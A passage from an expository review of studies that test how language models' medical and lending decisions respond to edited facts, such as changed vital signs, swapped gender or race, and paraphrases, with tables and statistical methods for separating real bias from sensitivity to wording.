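A tester can avoid most incoherent cases by editing more carefully. In *MedEinst*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built 5,383 counterfactual pairs covering 49 diseases. They started from simulated patients for whom two diagnoses were almost equally probable, and had a language model replace the findings that favoured one disease with findings from a medical knowledge base that favoured the other. Four physicians checked 1,500 pairs for plausibility, correct diagnoses and minimal editing, and 96.1% met the required standard.

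The models still did badly. GPT-5, since superseded, diagnosed 54.3% of the original cases correctly, but got both versions right in only 15.8% of pairs. Among the pairs where it got the original right, it repeated the old diagnosis for the edited patient in 52%, switched to the correct new diagnosis in 29%, and gave some third disease in 19%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeated the old diagnosis in 43% of the pairs where it got the original right, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 61%.

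These results support Turk's general finding, using edits that physicians accepted. The models would probably fail less often in practice, because the cases were deliberately hard. A diagnosis that starts out almost tied with its rival is also a poor baseline, since a model can get it right partly by luck.

### Changing vital signs in intensive-care notes

In *DeVisE*, Tagliabue, Boll and colleagues (2025) measured changes in predicted probabilities as well as in decisions, using notes on 1,001 intensive-care patients from the MIMIC database. They removed everything written after admission and asked eight language models, all since superseded, to predict whether each patient would die in hospital and which of four ranges the length of stay would fall into. They then changed one fact at a time, either age, gender, ethnicity or one of six vital signs, such as heart rate or oxygen saturation,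 producing 166,731 edited notes.

Tagliabue and colleagues used clinical guidelines to divide each vital sign into ranges. A normal value has severity 0, a high or low value 1, and a very high or very low value 2. The predicted risk of death and length of stay should rise when an edit increases severity and fall when an edit reduces it. For example, changing a heart rate from 89 to 120 beats per minute moves it from normal to very high, so both predictions should rise.

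The test was run on the full notes and on short templates that listed only the demographic facts and vital signs. The table gives averages over the eight models.

| Prediction | Type of note | Moved in the expected direction | Predicted class flipped | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | Full note | 67.1% | 4.4% | 62% |
| Death | Template | 87.9% | 21.9% | 84% |
| Length of stay | Full note | 65.2% | 3.4% | 29% |
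| Length of stay | Template | 81.0% | 29.0% | 26% |

On full notes, about a third of the edits failed to move the prediction in the expected direction. Tagliabue and colleagues suggest that the rest of the note dilutes the effect of a single vital sign. A smaller response may be reasonable, since a slightly fast heartbeat adds little to what a doctor already knows about a patient with advanced lung cancer, but a response in the wrong direction is harder to justify. The models mostly handle these numbers as expected in the templates, which contain little else, so testing on short, artificial cases can overstate how well a model handles real notes.

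The study also reports that over 90% of its monotonicity checks passed for both kinds of note. This is consistent with the table because the checks first average the predictions over all edits with the same change in severity. As with average response curves, this averaging hides violations in individual patients. On full notes, Phi-4 passed every check for predicted deaths, although only 73.1% of its individual predictions moved in the right direction.

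Accuracy was again a poor guide to how the models responded. Only 7% of the patients died, so a model that predicted survival for everyone would be right 93% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B had the same accuracy on the templates, and its other results suggest that it predicted survival for nearly everyone. Yet its predicted probability of death moved in the expected direction after 82.4% of edits. For length of stay, the models' predictions often moved in the expected direction but were hardly more accurate than random guessing, at about 25%.

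Some of the apparent violations may come from the severity scale. It treats a systolic blood pressure of 130 as worse than one of 115, though patients in the study averaged 129 and an intensive-care doctor might worry much more about low pressure. The study also varied systolic and diastolic pressure separately, which can produce impossible patients. Lowering the systolic pressure of a patient at 118/51 to 40 would give 40/51, but systolic pressure is by definition the higher of the two. Tagliabue and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats high and low values symmetrically and can select very rare values.

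Among the demographic facts, age had the largest effect, and the models generally predicted longer stays for older patients. Changing gender or ethnicity had smaller average effects but flipped up to 23% of predictions, mostly for patients near the boundary between two classes. Where ethnicity made a significant difference, most models predicted longer stays for Black patients and shorter ones for white patients.

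A single figure for "expected direction" can also hide a difference in how strongly a model responds to good and bad news. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) found that models responded more strongly to evidence that an intensive-care patient's breathing had worsened than to matched evidence that it had improved. With the current evidence held fixed, changing the earlier risk estimate from 10% to 90% raised the models' new estimates by 26.2 points. Some of that increase may be justified, because an earlier assessment can contain information that the current evidence lacks. The unequal response to matched evidence looks more like a fault, and a tester can find it only by making edits in both directions and reporting the results separately.

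### Asking a model what would change its answer

In all these tests, someone other than the model chooses the edit. A doctor might instead ask the model what would have to be different for it to reach another conclusion. In *Beyond Accuracy: Counterfactual Fragility and Demographic Bias in Clinical Evaluation of LLMs* (September 2026), Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi tested whether models can answer that question correctly, using 150 multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. After a model answered a question, they took the first option it had not chosen as the target. The model then had to rewrite the case with the smallest realistic change that would make the target correct, and answer the rewritten case. An attempt was valid if the new answer matched the target and the change was plausible and small.

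In one successful attempt, MedGemma 27B, a medical model from Google, had to edit a case so that the correct dose of heparin, a blood thinner, became 3,000 units. The patient was a man weighing 50 kg, and his original dose was 60 × 50 × 0.5 = 1,500 units. The model changed his weight to 100 kg and then gave the new dose correctly. In a failed attempt, GPT-4o mini had to change the answer to a question about the most specific biopsy finding in a man with an inflamed bowel. It changed the patient's sex to female, but its answer stayed the same.

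| Model | Correct on the original questions | Valid changes |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 27B | 87.1% | 63.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 82.9% | 25.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 81.6% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 79.4% | 24.7% |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 71.9% | 10.7% |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | 55.0% | 18.0% |

Only 228 of the 900 attempts (25.3%) were valid. In 385 of the 672 failures, the change did not produce the target answer. In another 175, the model changed too much of the case. In 104, it stated the target answer without changing the relevant facts, and the remaining eight had formatting errors.

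A model can fail this test and still respond correctly to a decisive fact. GPT-4o mini was right to keep its answer when the patient was changed to a woman, and its mistake was proposing that change. Some targets may have been impossible to reach with a small edit, because the procedure picked them by their position in the list rather than their medical relation to the original answer. No clinicians checked the plausibility judgements. GPT-4o mini made 837 of them and MedGemma made the other 63, and both were among the models being tested.

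Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, avoided the problem of unreachable targets. They described patients by age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol, and asked seven models, now superseded, to predict heart disease for all 1,936 combinations of values. This showed exactly which changes would alter each model's prediction and which of those changes was smallest. They did the same for income and house prices.

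When asked for any change that would alter the prediction, the models nearly always gave one that worked, but it was usually far larger than necessary. On heart disease, OpenAI's o3 overshot the smallest sufficient change by half the span of the data on average. When asked for the smallest change, the models tended to give one too small to alter the prediction. On the income task, the share of changes that worked fell from 97% to 36%, and on heart disease no model found the smallest change more than 19% of the time. A doctor who relied on such an answer might believe that a modest fall in blood pressure would move a patient out of the high-risk group when the model would still predict disease.

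Larger models may be better at making edits that change their own answers. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested ten open models on film reviews and on whether one sentence follows from another. Each doubling of model size added about 12 percentage points to the share of a model's edits that changed its answer. But Mayne and colleagues found no clear relation between a model's general ability and its success. Kalyvas and colleagues also found that asking a model to name its key evidence first made its edits look more like human reasoning but less likely to change its answer.

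Anyone checking such an explanation should submit the changed case in a new conversation. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, found that the model's next answer was strongly affected when its original answer and the request for a changed case were still in the conversation. A doctor who wants to know whether a lower blood pressure would change a prediction can skip the explanation and enter the case with the lower value in a new conversation.

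## Clinical and lending models when an irrelevant detail changes

A doctor wants a model's advice to change when a HER2 result is reversed, but not when the patient's name changes from Keisha to DeShawn. Invariance tests check the second requirement. Their results are harder to interpret because a language model can give different answers to identical text. A tester has to measure how often the answer changes when the text stays the same, and check whether the changes after a name swap favour one group.

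### Swapping gender in emergency records

Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, tested five language models on emergency triage, in which a nurse decides how urgently each arriving patient needs care. They took 9,368 emergency department cases from the Boston hospital that supplies the MIMIC database and turned each into a short description of the patient's age, gender, main complaint, vital signs and medications. The records contain no names, so they added a first name typical of the patient's gender and race. Each model rated the patients from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent).

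Young and Matthews made the second version of each case by changing the patient's gender and choosing a new name from the same racial group. Keisha, a 59-year-old woman with abdominal pain and rapid breathing, became DeShawn, a 59-year-old man with the same vital signs. They cite counterfactual fairness as their framework, but their swap is an input edit. They left 22 cases unpaired because a swap would make no sense, as with prostate complaints, and 9,346 pairs remained.

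They report each model's flip rate and its female-to-male under-triage ratio, which shows the direction of the flips. The ratio is the number of flips in which the woman got the less urgent rating divided by the number in which the man did. The term "under-triage" implies that the less urgent rating is wrong, but a pair alone does not show which rating is right. The last three columns of the table are calculated from the first two numbers.

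| Model | Flip rate | Female-to-male ratio | Woman rated less urgent | Man rated less urgent | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 | 8.2% | 3.8% | 4.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 | 6.7% | 5.0% | 1.7 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 | 5.2% | 4.7% | 0.5 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 | 6.1% | 6.6% | −0.5 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 0.92 | 21.0% | 22.8% | −1.8 |

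Nemotron changed its rating for almost half the patients, and the changes slightly favoured women. DeepSeek changed its rating for only 12%, but those changes disadvantaged the woman more than twice as often as they favoured her. The ratios for GPT-4.1 Nano and Mistral are compatible with no preference.

Chest pain produced the most lopsided results. DeepSeek rated the woman less urgent in 91 of these pairs and the man less urgent in 10, and Gemini's corresponding ratio was 4.83. Men have more heart attacks than women of the same age, which could justify some difference. But that gap narrows with age, whereas Gemini's ratio across all complaints rose from 0.91 for patients under 45 to 2.13 for those aged 65 and over.

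Other models have shown the opposite tendency. *Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models, now superseded, on 12 versions of each emergency record, one for every combination of two sexes and six racial groups. Wherever ratings differed significantly by sex, the women's were more urgent on average. OpenAI's o3-mini showed no significant difference by sex or race.

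### How many flips are chance

Before the experiment, Young and Matthews decided to attribute a flip rate below 5% to chance, and all five models exceeded 5%. They then ran Gemini twice on each of 500 descriptions without changing the text, and the rating differed in 2 of the 499 usable pairs (0.4%). They did not repeat runs for the other four models.

The experiment also included a "blind" condition, with the name, age and gender removed from every description and "he" and "she" replaced with "they". The two versions of a case then contain the same words, so any remaining flips should be run-to-run variation.

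| Model | Flip rate, full description | Flip rate, blind | Flip rate, fairness instruction | Ratio, blind | Ratio, fairness instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 11.3% | 1.00 | 2.12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 11.7% | 1.22 | 1.10 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 38.1% | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 34.3% | 0.93 | 1.05 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 48.9% | 0.99 | 0.96 |

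When the two descriptions were identical, Gemini's flips almost disappeared, so the name and gender probably caused nearly all of them. DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron flipped about as often as when the descriptions differed, or more often. Their flip rates are therefore not evidence that they respond to gender, although Young and Matthews conclude that all five models do. The comparison is only approximate, because a model may be less stable when it has less information.

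DeepSeek's ratio is much better evidence than its flip rate. Chance flips should disadvantage women and men equally often, as the flips did in the blind condition. With the name and gender present, flips disadvantaged the woman more than twice as often as the man. The ratio was 1.57 when Young and Matthews changed only the gender, and 1.02 when they changed only the name, to another of the same gender. The stated gender therefore seems to matter most, with a matching name strengthening its effect.

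Their ratios do not support their other conclusion, that age accounts for part of DeepSeek's bias. The ratio was 1.25 after they removed the name and gender and 1.00 after they also removed age, but the two ratios come from different comparisons. The first comes from comparing edited descriptions with the originals, which still state the gender, and the second from comparing two identical descriptions. Both versions of a patient have the same age, so age alone cannot explain why a model rates them differently.

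### Hiding the details or asking for fairness

Hiding gender prevents a model from using it directly, but the blind condition also hid age, which matters in triage. DeepSeek's agreement with the nurses' ratings fell from 0.54 to 0.45 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Gemini's fell only from 0.60 to 0.58.

Young and Matthews also told the models to ignore demographics and rely only on clinical signs. This barely changed DeepSeek's ratio, while Gemini's fell from 1.34 to 1.10. Mistral's flip rate roughly tripled, and GPT-4.1 Nano's roughly quadrupled. Without repeated runs under the same instruction, nobody can tell whether the instruction made these two models more sensitive to gender or just less stable.

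Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the flip rates of four models to between 47% and 64%. Gemini's stayed at 11.6%, but only because it now rated 93% of patients as needing resuscitation.

### Calibrated for both genders and still unequal

A common fairness check is whether a rating means the same thing for each group. Young and Matthews looked up which patients the hospital had admitted and compared the admission rates of women and men with the same rating. For DeepSeek, the largest gap at any rating level was 1.3 percentage points, well under their limit of 3. DeepSeek was thus well calibrated by gender, even though it had the strongest bias against women in the paired test.

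Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women have identical records, and a model moves 50 of the women from level 2 to the less urgent level 3. Half of those 50 need admission.

| Rating | Men | Men admitted | Women | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 | 500 | 300 (60%) | 450 | 275 (61%) |
| Level 3 | 500 | 200 (40%) | 550 | 225 (41%) |

The admission rates differ by about one point at each level, so the model passes the calibration check. But a tenth of the women who would have been at level 2 if they were men wait longer because of their gender, and a hospital that audits only calibration would miss this. These 50 women barely affect the rates because they are borderline cases, less sick than most people at level 2 and sicker than most at level 3.

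### ChatGPT Health and the reassuring friend

Patients also add their own details, such as a friend's opinion that the symptoms are nothing to worry about. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Within weeks, OpenAI reported that about 40 million people used it daily, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026).

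In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026), Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health from 9 to 11 January, when it ran on GPT-5-mini according to their log. They wrote 30 medical scenarios, each with and without test results, making 60 vignettes (short case descriptions). They ran each vignette under 16 conditions, covering every combination of two races and two genders, with or without a comment from family or friends playing down the symptoms, and with or without an obstacle to getting care. ChatGPT Health had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to an emergency department immediately.

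In half of the vignettes, the physicians who set the correct answers accepted two adjacent levels. For these borderline cases, the recommendation differed from its baseline in 8 of 240 responses without the comment (3.3%) and 32 of 240 with it (13.3%), so shifts were four times as common with the comment. The published odds ratio, which compares odds rather than frequencies, is 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6). It is higher than the 4.5 given by the raw counts because it comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between cases.

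A reassuring comment should lower the recommended urgency, if it has any effect. According to the abstract, most shifts went that way, but Ramaswamy and colleagues give the count as 21 of 40 in their replies to the journal's reviewers, so the other 19 went towards more urgent care. Only eight of the 40 shifts occurred without the comment, so at least 11 of the 32 with it were towards more urgent care. The comment seems to have made the recommendations less stable as well as less urgent overall. Little of this was dangerous by the physicians' standard, because only 3 of the 480 borderline responses fell below the lowest acceptable level.

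Race and gender had no significant effect, but the study was too small to establish invariance. Among clear cases that needed a doctor within 48 hours or more urgent care, ChatGPT Health under-triaged Black patients in 19 of 112 responses and white patients in 16 of 112. The odds ratio was 1.96, with an interval from 0.5 to 7.5, so the effect could be anything from a large advantage to a large disadvantage. The counts for women and men were also 19 and 16. The prompts never stated that a patient was white, so the race test compared mentioning that a patient is Black with not mentioning race.

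The clearest failure involved irrelevant laboratory results. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT Health displayed a banner with a crisis line in all 16 conditions without laboratory results. It never displayed the banner when normal results were included, although normal blood tests do not make a suicidal patient safe. Including results had the opposite effect in another scenario, where the banner appeared in all 16 conditions with them and in only 7 without them.

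The study's best-known finding is that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies. This figure measures accuracy, because it compares the recommendations with physicians' answers rather than with each other. It comes from 64 responses to only four vignettes, two about asthma and two about a diabetic emergency. Of the 33 errors, 28 concerned asthma. In a later test of four textbook emergencies, including stroke, ChatGPT Health made no such errors in 128 responses.

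### Replies and retests

According to Pulse, a British magazine for doctors, an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health and that the company continuously updates the model. One of the journal's reviewers objected that the 960 responses should not count as 960 separate tests, since the conditions rarely changed the output. This is a fair criticism of the accuracy figures, but an invariance test checks whether the output changes, so a lack of change is a result.

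In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) ran the 60 published vignettes on six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but not on ChatGPT Health. They used only one of the 16 conditions, so they were mainly retesting accuracy. But they also varied the format of the question and answer, another detail that should not affect how urgently a patient needs care.

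On the four emergency vignettes, the models under-triaged 17% of cases in the original format. When the same facts came in a patient's own words, they under-triaged 50% if they could answer freely and 21% if they had to answer with a single letter. All the free answers that counted as errors were scored as advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, though many of them told the patient to be seen that day, and to go to an emergency department if a reading was high. The scoring had to reduce this conditional advice to one of four levels, which may explain part of the difference.

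Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested two models on two of the emergencies, asthma and the diabetic one, under all 16 conditions. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time. Claude Opus did so in 7 of the 16 conditions for asthma and 9 for the diabetic emergency, and its recommendations varied most when someone had played down the symptoms. Reassuring comments may therefore affect some models even in clear emergencies, where Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant effect on ChatGPT Health.

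### Using a model to measure bias in human triage

Gender swaps can also be used to study people. Nobody can show a nurse the same patient twice with a different gender, but a model trained to imitate nurses can rate both versions. Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *A Counterfactual LLM Framework for Detecting Human Biases*, did this with emergency records from Bordeaux University Hospital in three steps:

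1. They trained a language model on 72,444 visits to predict the urgency level that the triage nurse had chosen. Its agreement with the nurses on new cases was 0.72, on the same scale as before.
2. Another language model rewrote a further 72,444 records, changing the patient's gender and leaving the medical content alone. Two people checked 500 of the rewrites and found none that had changed the clinical facts or invented new ones.
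3. The trained model rated both versions of each record.

The rating changed in 8.4% of pairs. When the patient's sex was changed from male to female, changes to a less urgent rating outnumbered changes to a more urgent one by 1.3 percentage points. When it was changed from female to male, changes to a more urgent rating outnumbered the others by 0.8 points. Guerra-Adames and colleagues add these figures and conclude that women are 2.1 points more likely to get a less urgent rating, which they scale up to more than 200,000 ratings a year in France.

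Adding the two figures counts the gap twice, because both estimate the same difference between the female and male versions, on two groups of patients. Averaging them is correct and gives about 1.1 points, and roughly half as many ratings. The paper's own average difference, 0.011 of a level, fits the lower estimate. The Bordeaux results are also inconsistent. The table gives 3.6% less urgent and 3.8% more urgent changes when men become women, a difference of −0.2 points, not 1.3. The figures from a replication on the Boston records are consistent with each other and average about 2.2 points.

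Measured in percentage points, Gemini's bias of 1.7 is close to the estimates for human triage, and only DeepSeek's, at 4.4, is clearly higher. Young and Matthews describe the bias in their models as much larger than the French 2.1%, but they compare a ratio with a difference in percentage points.

It is uncertain how much of the gap comes from the nurses. A model can have biases from its earlier training, so Guerra-Adames and colleagues also trained a smaller model on the Bordeaux records alone. The smaller model showed a similar asymmetry on one measure and a weaker one on another, which suggests that much of the pattern comes from the records. But nurses also see unrecorded signs, such as pallor or visible distress. If men tended to look sicker than women with the same written record, an unbiased nurse would rate them as more urgent, and the model would learn to associate being male with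 urgency.

When the researchers hid the field for sex and changed only the text, the ratings moved in the same direction whether men became women (a net 12 points) or women became men (a net 10 points). An effect of gender should change direction when the swap is reversed, so most of this movement must come from the rewriting itself. The movement is also several times larger than the gap the researchers set out to measure.

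### Language models as loan underwriters

Race should make no difference to a loan decision, and using it against an applicant is illegal in the United States. For *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (2024), Bowen, Price, Stein and Yang took data from real mortgage applications and varied the applicant's stated race and credit score. They asked language models, all since superseded, whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate.

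The models recommended more refusals and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants. On average, a Black applicant needed a credit score about 120 points higher to have the same chance of approval, and about 30 points higher to get the same interest rate. The gaps were largest for applicants with low credit scores and for riskier loans. They appeared in several generations of models from three companies.

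A gap in points is the effect of race divided by the effect of one point of credit score, so these figures do not mean that race mattered four times as much for approval as for interest. Suppose that stating an applicant is Black lowers the chance of approval by 6 percentage points. If each point of credit score raises that chance by 0.05 percentage points, the gap is 120 points, but if each raises it by 0.2, the gap is only 30. A small effect of race can therefore produce a large gap when credit score has little effect on the model's output. To interpret the invariance test, a lender also needs a directional test of the credit score.

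Telling the models to make unbiased decisions eliminated the average approval gap and reduced the interest gap. That is more encouraging than the triage results, but race could still affect individual applicants even when the average gap is zero. Under a similar instruction in *EQUITRIAGE*, Mistral's ratio was nearly balanced at 1.05, but its flip rate rose to 34.3%. A lender that relies on such an instruction should also count how many individual decisions change with the stated race, and compare that with how many change when unchanged applications are run again.

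## Telling a real effect from general sensitivity to wording

Young and Matthews found that Gemini changed 0.4% of its ratings in repeated runs on identical text, but a model that is steady on identical text can still react to any rewording. To measure how often rewording alone changes an answer, a tester needs a baseline edit that keeps the meaning and is unrelated to gender or race, such as replacing "began" with "started". A dispute over MedPerturb, a set of medical cases, shows how much the conclusions can depend on the baseline edit.

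### The MedPerturb experiment

*The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared four language models, all since superseded, with 36 medical students. A small language model edited 100 cases in four ways: swapping the patient's gender, removing it, making the patient sound uncertain, or making the tone more "colorful" with exclamations and words like "really". The four models and the students answered three yes-or-no questions about each version: whether the patient could manage at home, should see a clinician, and needed a test or referral. The paper concluded that gender and style influenced the models more than the humans.

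They based this on mutual information, which measures how well the answers to the original cases predict the answers to the edited ones. This is a poor way to compare models with people when the two groups answer yes at different rates, because mutual information is always low when nearly all the answers are the same. For example, a model that answers yes in 99 of 100 cases and gives exactly the same answers after the edit would have a mutual information of 0.06. A group of students that answers yes in half the cases and changes 10% of its answers, equally in both directions, would have a mutual information of 0.37, and so would look steadier than the model, even though none of the model's answers changed. The models in the experiment recommended tests or referrals in nearly every case and home care in almost none, so at least part of the reported difference may come from the measure.

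The students changed their recommendations less often than the models did under some kinds of edit, but more often when GPT-4 turned the cases into conversations or summaries.

### Why an edit changes more than the intended fact

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, objected instead that the experiment had no baseline edit. They tested two models derived from DeepSeek-R1 on 919 diagnostic questions from medical exams, leaving out those where gender matters clinically. They swapped the patient's gender in each question and, separately, reworded one sentence without changing its meaning.

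| Model | Flip rate, gender swap | Flip rate, paraphrase | Chance of a difference this large if gender has no extra effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 14.9% | 14.1% | 27% |
| 70 billion parameters | 7.4% | 6.0% | 4% |

The figure of 14.9% is not strong evidence by itself that the smaller model responds to gender, because the gender swap flipped only about seven more answers than the paraphrase did, which could easily be chance. The larger model changed its answers less often overall, but the gender swap flipped about 13 more than the paraphrase did. That difference was statistically significant, so gender probably had a small effect of its own on the larger model.

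A tester cannot change a patient's gender in a text without changing words. They can replace "male" with "female", change the pronouns, or choose a new name. Each version of this change also alters the text in ways unrelated to gender, such as how common its words are. Causal researchers call such an edit a compound treatment because it combines the intended change with a change of wording. The effect of gender alone is not well defined, although the effect of the whole edit is.

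Yang and colleagues do not try to remove the change of wording. They estimate how large its effect is by making a paraphrase of similar size for every edit:

1. They measure the share of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the edit changes. In one message of 58 tokens, a 28-year-old woman writes that her arms sometimes ache when she sneezes. Swapping her gender changes one token, or 1.7%.
2. They ask GPT-5.2 to paraphrase the original while changing the same share of tokens, to within 0.5 percentage points. In this message, it replaced "somewhat intense" with "fairly intense".
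3. If 50 attempts all miss the target, they usually keep the closest one that changes fewer tokens than the edit did.

The size of the paraphrase affects the flip rate. On a small Llama model, raising the share of changed tokens from 5% to 60% increased the flip rate for the home-care question from 6% to 14%. Comparing a one-word gender swap with a thorough rewrite would therefore make almost any model look unbiased.

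The test will miss some real effects if the paraphrases change the meaning a little, because the baseline will then be too high. In the example, a "fairly intense" ache may be slightly worse than a "somewhat intense" one, and a doctor could reasonably care more about that difference than about the patient's gender. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say that a null result does not prove there is no effect.

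### The paired test

Some cases are close calls, and a model will change its answer to them after almost any edit. The test therefore compares the two edits within each case. If d measures how far the output moves between two versions, the score for case i is

Δᵢ = d(original, gender-swapped) − d(original, paraphrased)

A case that moves equally under both edits scores zero. A one-sided t-test then divides the average score by its standard error to check whether the average is further above zero than chance would explain.

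A flip rate is a single number for the whole dataset, so Yang and colleagues test it by resampling. They draw 919 questions at random from the original 919, allowing repeats, and recalculate both flip rates on the same draw. They do this 10,000 times and count how often the gender swap's flip rate is no higher than the paraphrase's. This gave the 27% and 4% in the table.

### Flips, divergence and direction

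Suppose a model gives a 95% probability that a patient needs a referral, and 85% after the tester changes the patient from a man to a woman. The answer is yes both times, so the flip rate does not register the change. A divergence between the two sets of probabilities does. Yang and colleagues mainly use the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P and Q are the probabilities of each answer before and after the edit, and M is their average, it is

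JSD = ½ Σ Pₖ log₂(Pₖ ÷ Mₖ) + ½ Σ Qₖ log₂(Qₖ ÷ Mₖ)

where k runs over the possible answers. The result lies between 0, for identical probabilities, and 1, for complete disagreement. The shift from 95% to 85% gives 0.021. If a paraphrase moves the same patient only from 95% to 93%, the divergence is 0.001, so this patient's score in the paired test is 0.020.

Simulations by Yang and colleagues showed that divergences detect moderate effects far more reliably than flip rates or mutual information. The difference was greatest when a model gave nearly every case the same answer. But calculating divergences requires the model's output probabilities, which many commercial models do not provide.

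A divergence does not show which way the output moved. For that, Yang and colleagues use a regression on the log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)):

change in log-odds = β × d + error

Here d is 1 if the edit changes the patient from a man to a woman and −1 if it does the reverse, and we measure the change relative to the baseline edit. If β is negative, the model is less likely to output yes when the patient is a woman. The next table shows two imaginary models, each tested on one man and one woman. For simplicity, we assume the baseline edits have no effect.

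| | Man becomes a woman | Woman becomes a man | Flip rate | Average divergence | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that favours men | 95% → 85% | 85% → 95% | 0 | 0.021 | −1.21 |
| Model that any edit makes less certain | 95% → 85% | 95% → 85% | 0 | 0.021 | 0 |

Only the regression distinguishes the biased model from the unsteady one. The female-to-male ratio in the triage experiment served the same purpose for decisions.

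### What survived the comparison

Yang and colleagues then repeated the MedPerturb experiment on two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They tested four edits on three questions with five measures, for a total of 120 tests across the two models. After they corrected for the number of tests, only five showed a larger effect than the matched paraphrases. All five involved the colorful edit on the smaller model, and none of the 60 gender tests was significant.

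Comparing the edits with repeated runs would have led to a different conclusion. Of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 showed more change than repeated runs of the original text, including two for the gender swap, but 12 of those 14 were not significant when compared with paraphrases. Some of this difference may arise because the two comparisons used different measures.

The style edits were also much larger than their descriptions suggest. The median colorful edit changed 53% of the tokens, and the one for the woman with aching arms made 222 token changes to a 58-token message. GPT-5.2 often could not produce a paraphrase that changed as much, so the baseline for these edits was too low. This makes the null results for style more convincing and the five significant results less so.

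The method can detect real effects. When Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked the models whether the patient was male, the answers flipped in 87% and 96% of cases, far more than after a paraphrase. They also found a subtler bias in job classification, using 4,472 short biographies of professors and nurses. Changing the subject to a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 in two Qwen3 models, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to about 38%. But the models' confidence in most answers was so high that the flip rate was less than one percentage point higher after the gender swap than after a paraphrase. A tester who counted only flips would probably have concluded that the models were unbiased.

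The null results on medical cases are weaker evidence than the count of 5 in 120 suggests. The larger DeepSeek model's extra flips amounted to 1.4% of the exam questions, and an effect that small would be very hard to detect with 100 cases. Most of the tests also ignored direction. This matters for Yang and colleagues' retest of DiscrimEval, a set of 70 scenarios about decisions such as whether to approve a request. Describing the person as Black instead of white raised the larger Llama model's log-odds of answering yes by 1.00 on average, enough to move a probability from 50% to 73%. None of the 14 demographic changes, including this one, differed significantly from paraphrasing in its effect. But the measures were unsigned, so they could not distinguish a consistent shift towards yes from equally large shifts that go both ways and cancel out. Paraphrases could cause the second kind, while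 the first would still be an effect of race, so the null result does not rule out such an effect.

Showing that an effect is negligible requires an equivalence test, which checks whether the plausible range of the effect lies entirely within a margin too small to matter. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) used this approach on 24 configurations of 17 models. They varied the patient's race and sex, sometimes stating them and sometimes only implying them with a name. None of 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction, and every difference in rated pain was equivalent to zero within one point on a ten-point scale. The evidence on opioids was weaker because their first study could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points. The choice of model and settings mattered far more than the patient's identity.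 Across configurations, the share of responses giving the white male patient the high opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93%.

The layout of a test can also affect the results more than the attribute being tested. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five models on hiring, lending and triage and found no demographic difference that survived correction. A candidate's position in the list had the largest effect. The wording of the instructions at one point seemed to have an effect of −0.32, but this shrank to −0.01 once they accounted for the two racial groups having been given different applications.

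### Physicians as the standard of stability

None of this resolves the original claim that models are less steady than people. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) tested that claim again, with ten physicians in place of the students. GPT-4o made similar edits to gender and tone, but was told to add at most one or two words of emphasis or doubt per sentence. The physicians and five now-superseded models answered the same three questions. The correct answer was the majority verdict of three physicians on the original case.

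When a language model rewrites test material, it can change the content by mistake. This problem affects tests of reward models, which score other models' answers, as well as tests that use medical cases. Gourabathina and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on "stable" cases, where the physicians' majority verdict was the same before and after the edit. The table shows changes in accuracy in percentage points. The columns for each kind of edit are averages calculated from the paper's detailed results.

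| | Accuracy on originals | Gender edits, all cases | Gender edits, stable cases | Tone edits, stable cases | All edits, stable cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 90.5% | −2.2 | +0.3 | +1.3 | +0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 91.7% | −3.4 | −1.8 | −5.4 | −3.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 89.7% | −2.2 | −2.0 | −4.9 | −3.5 |
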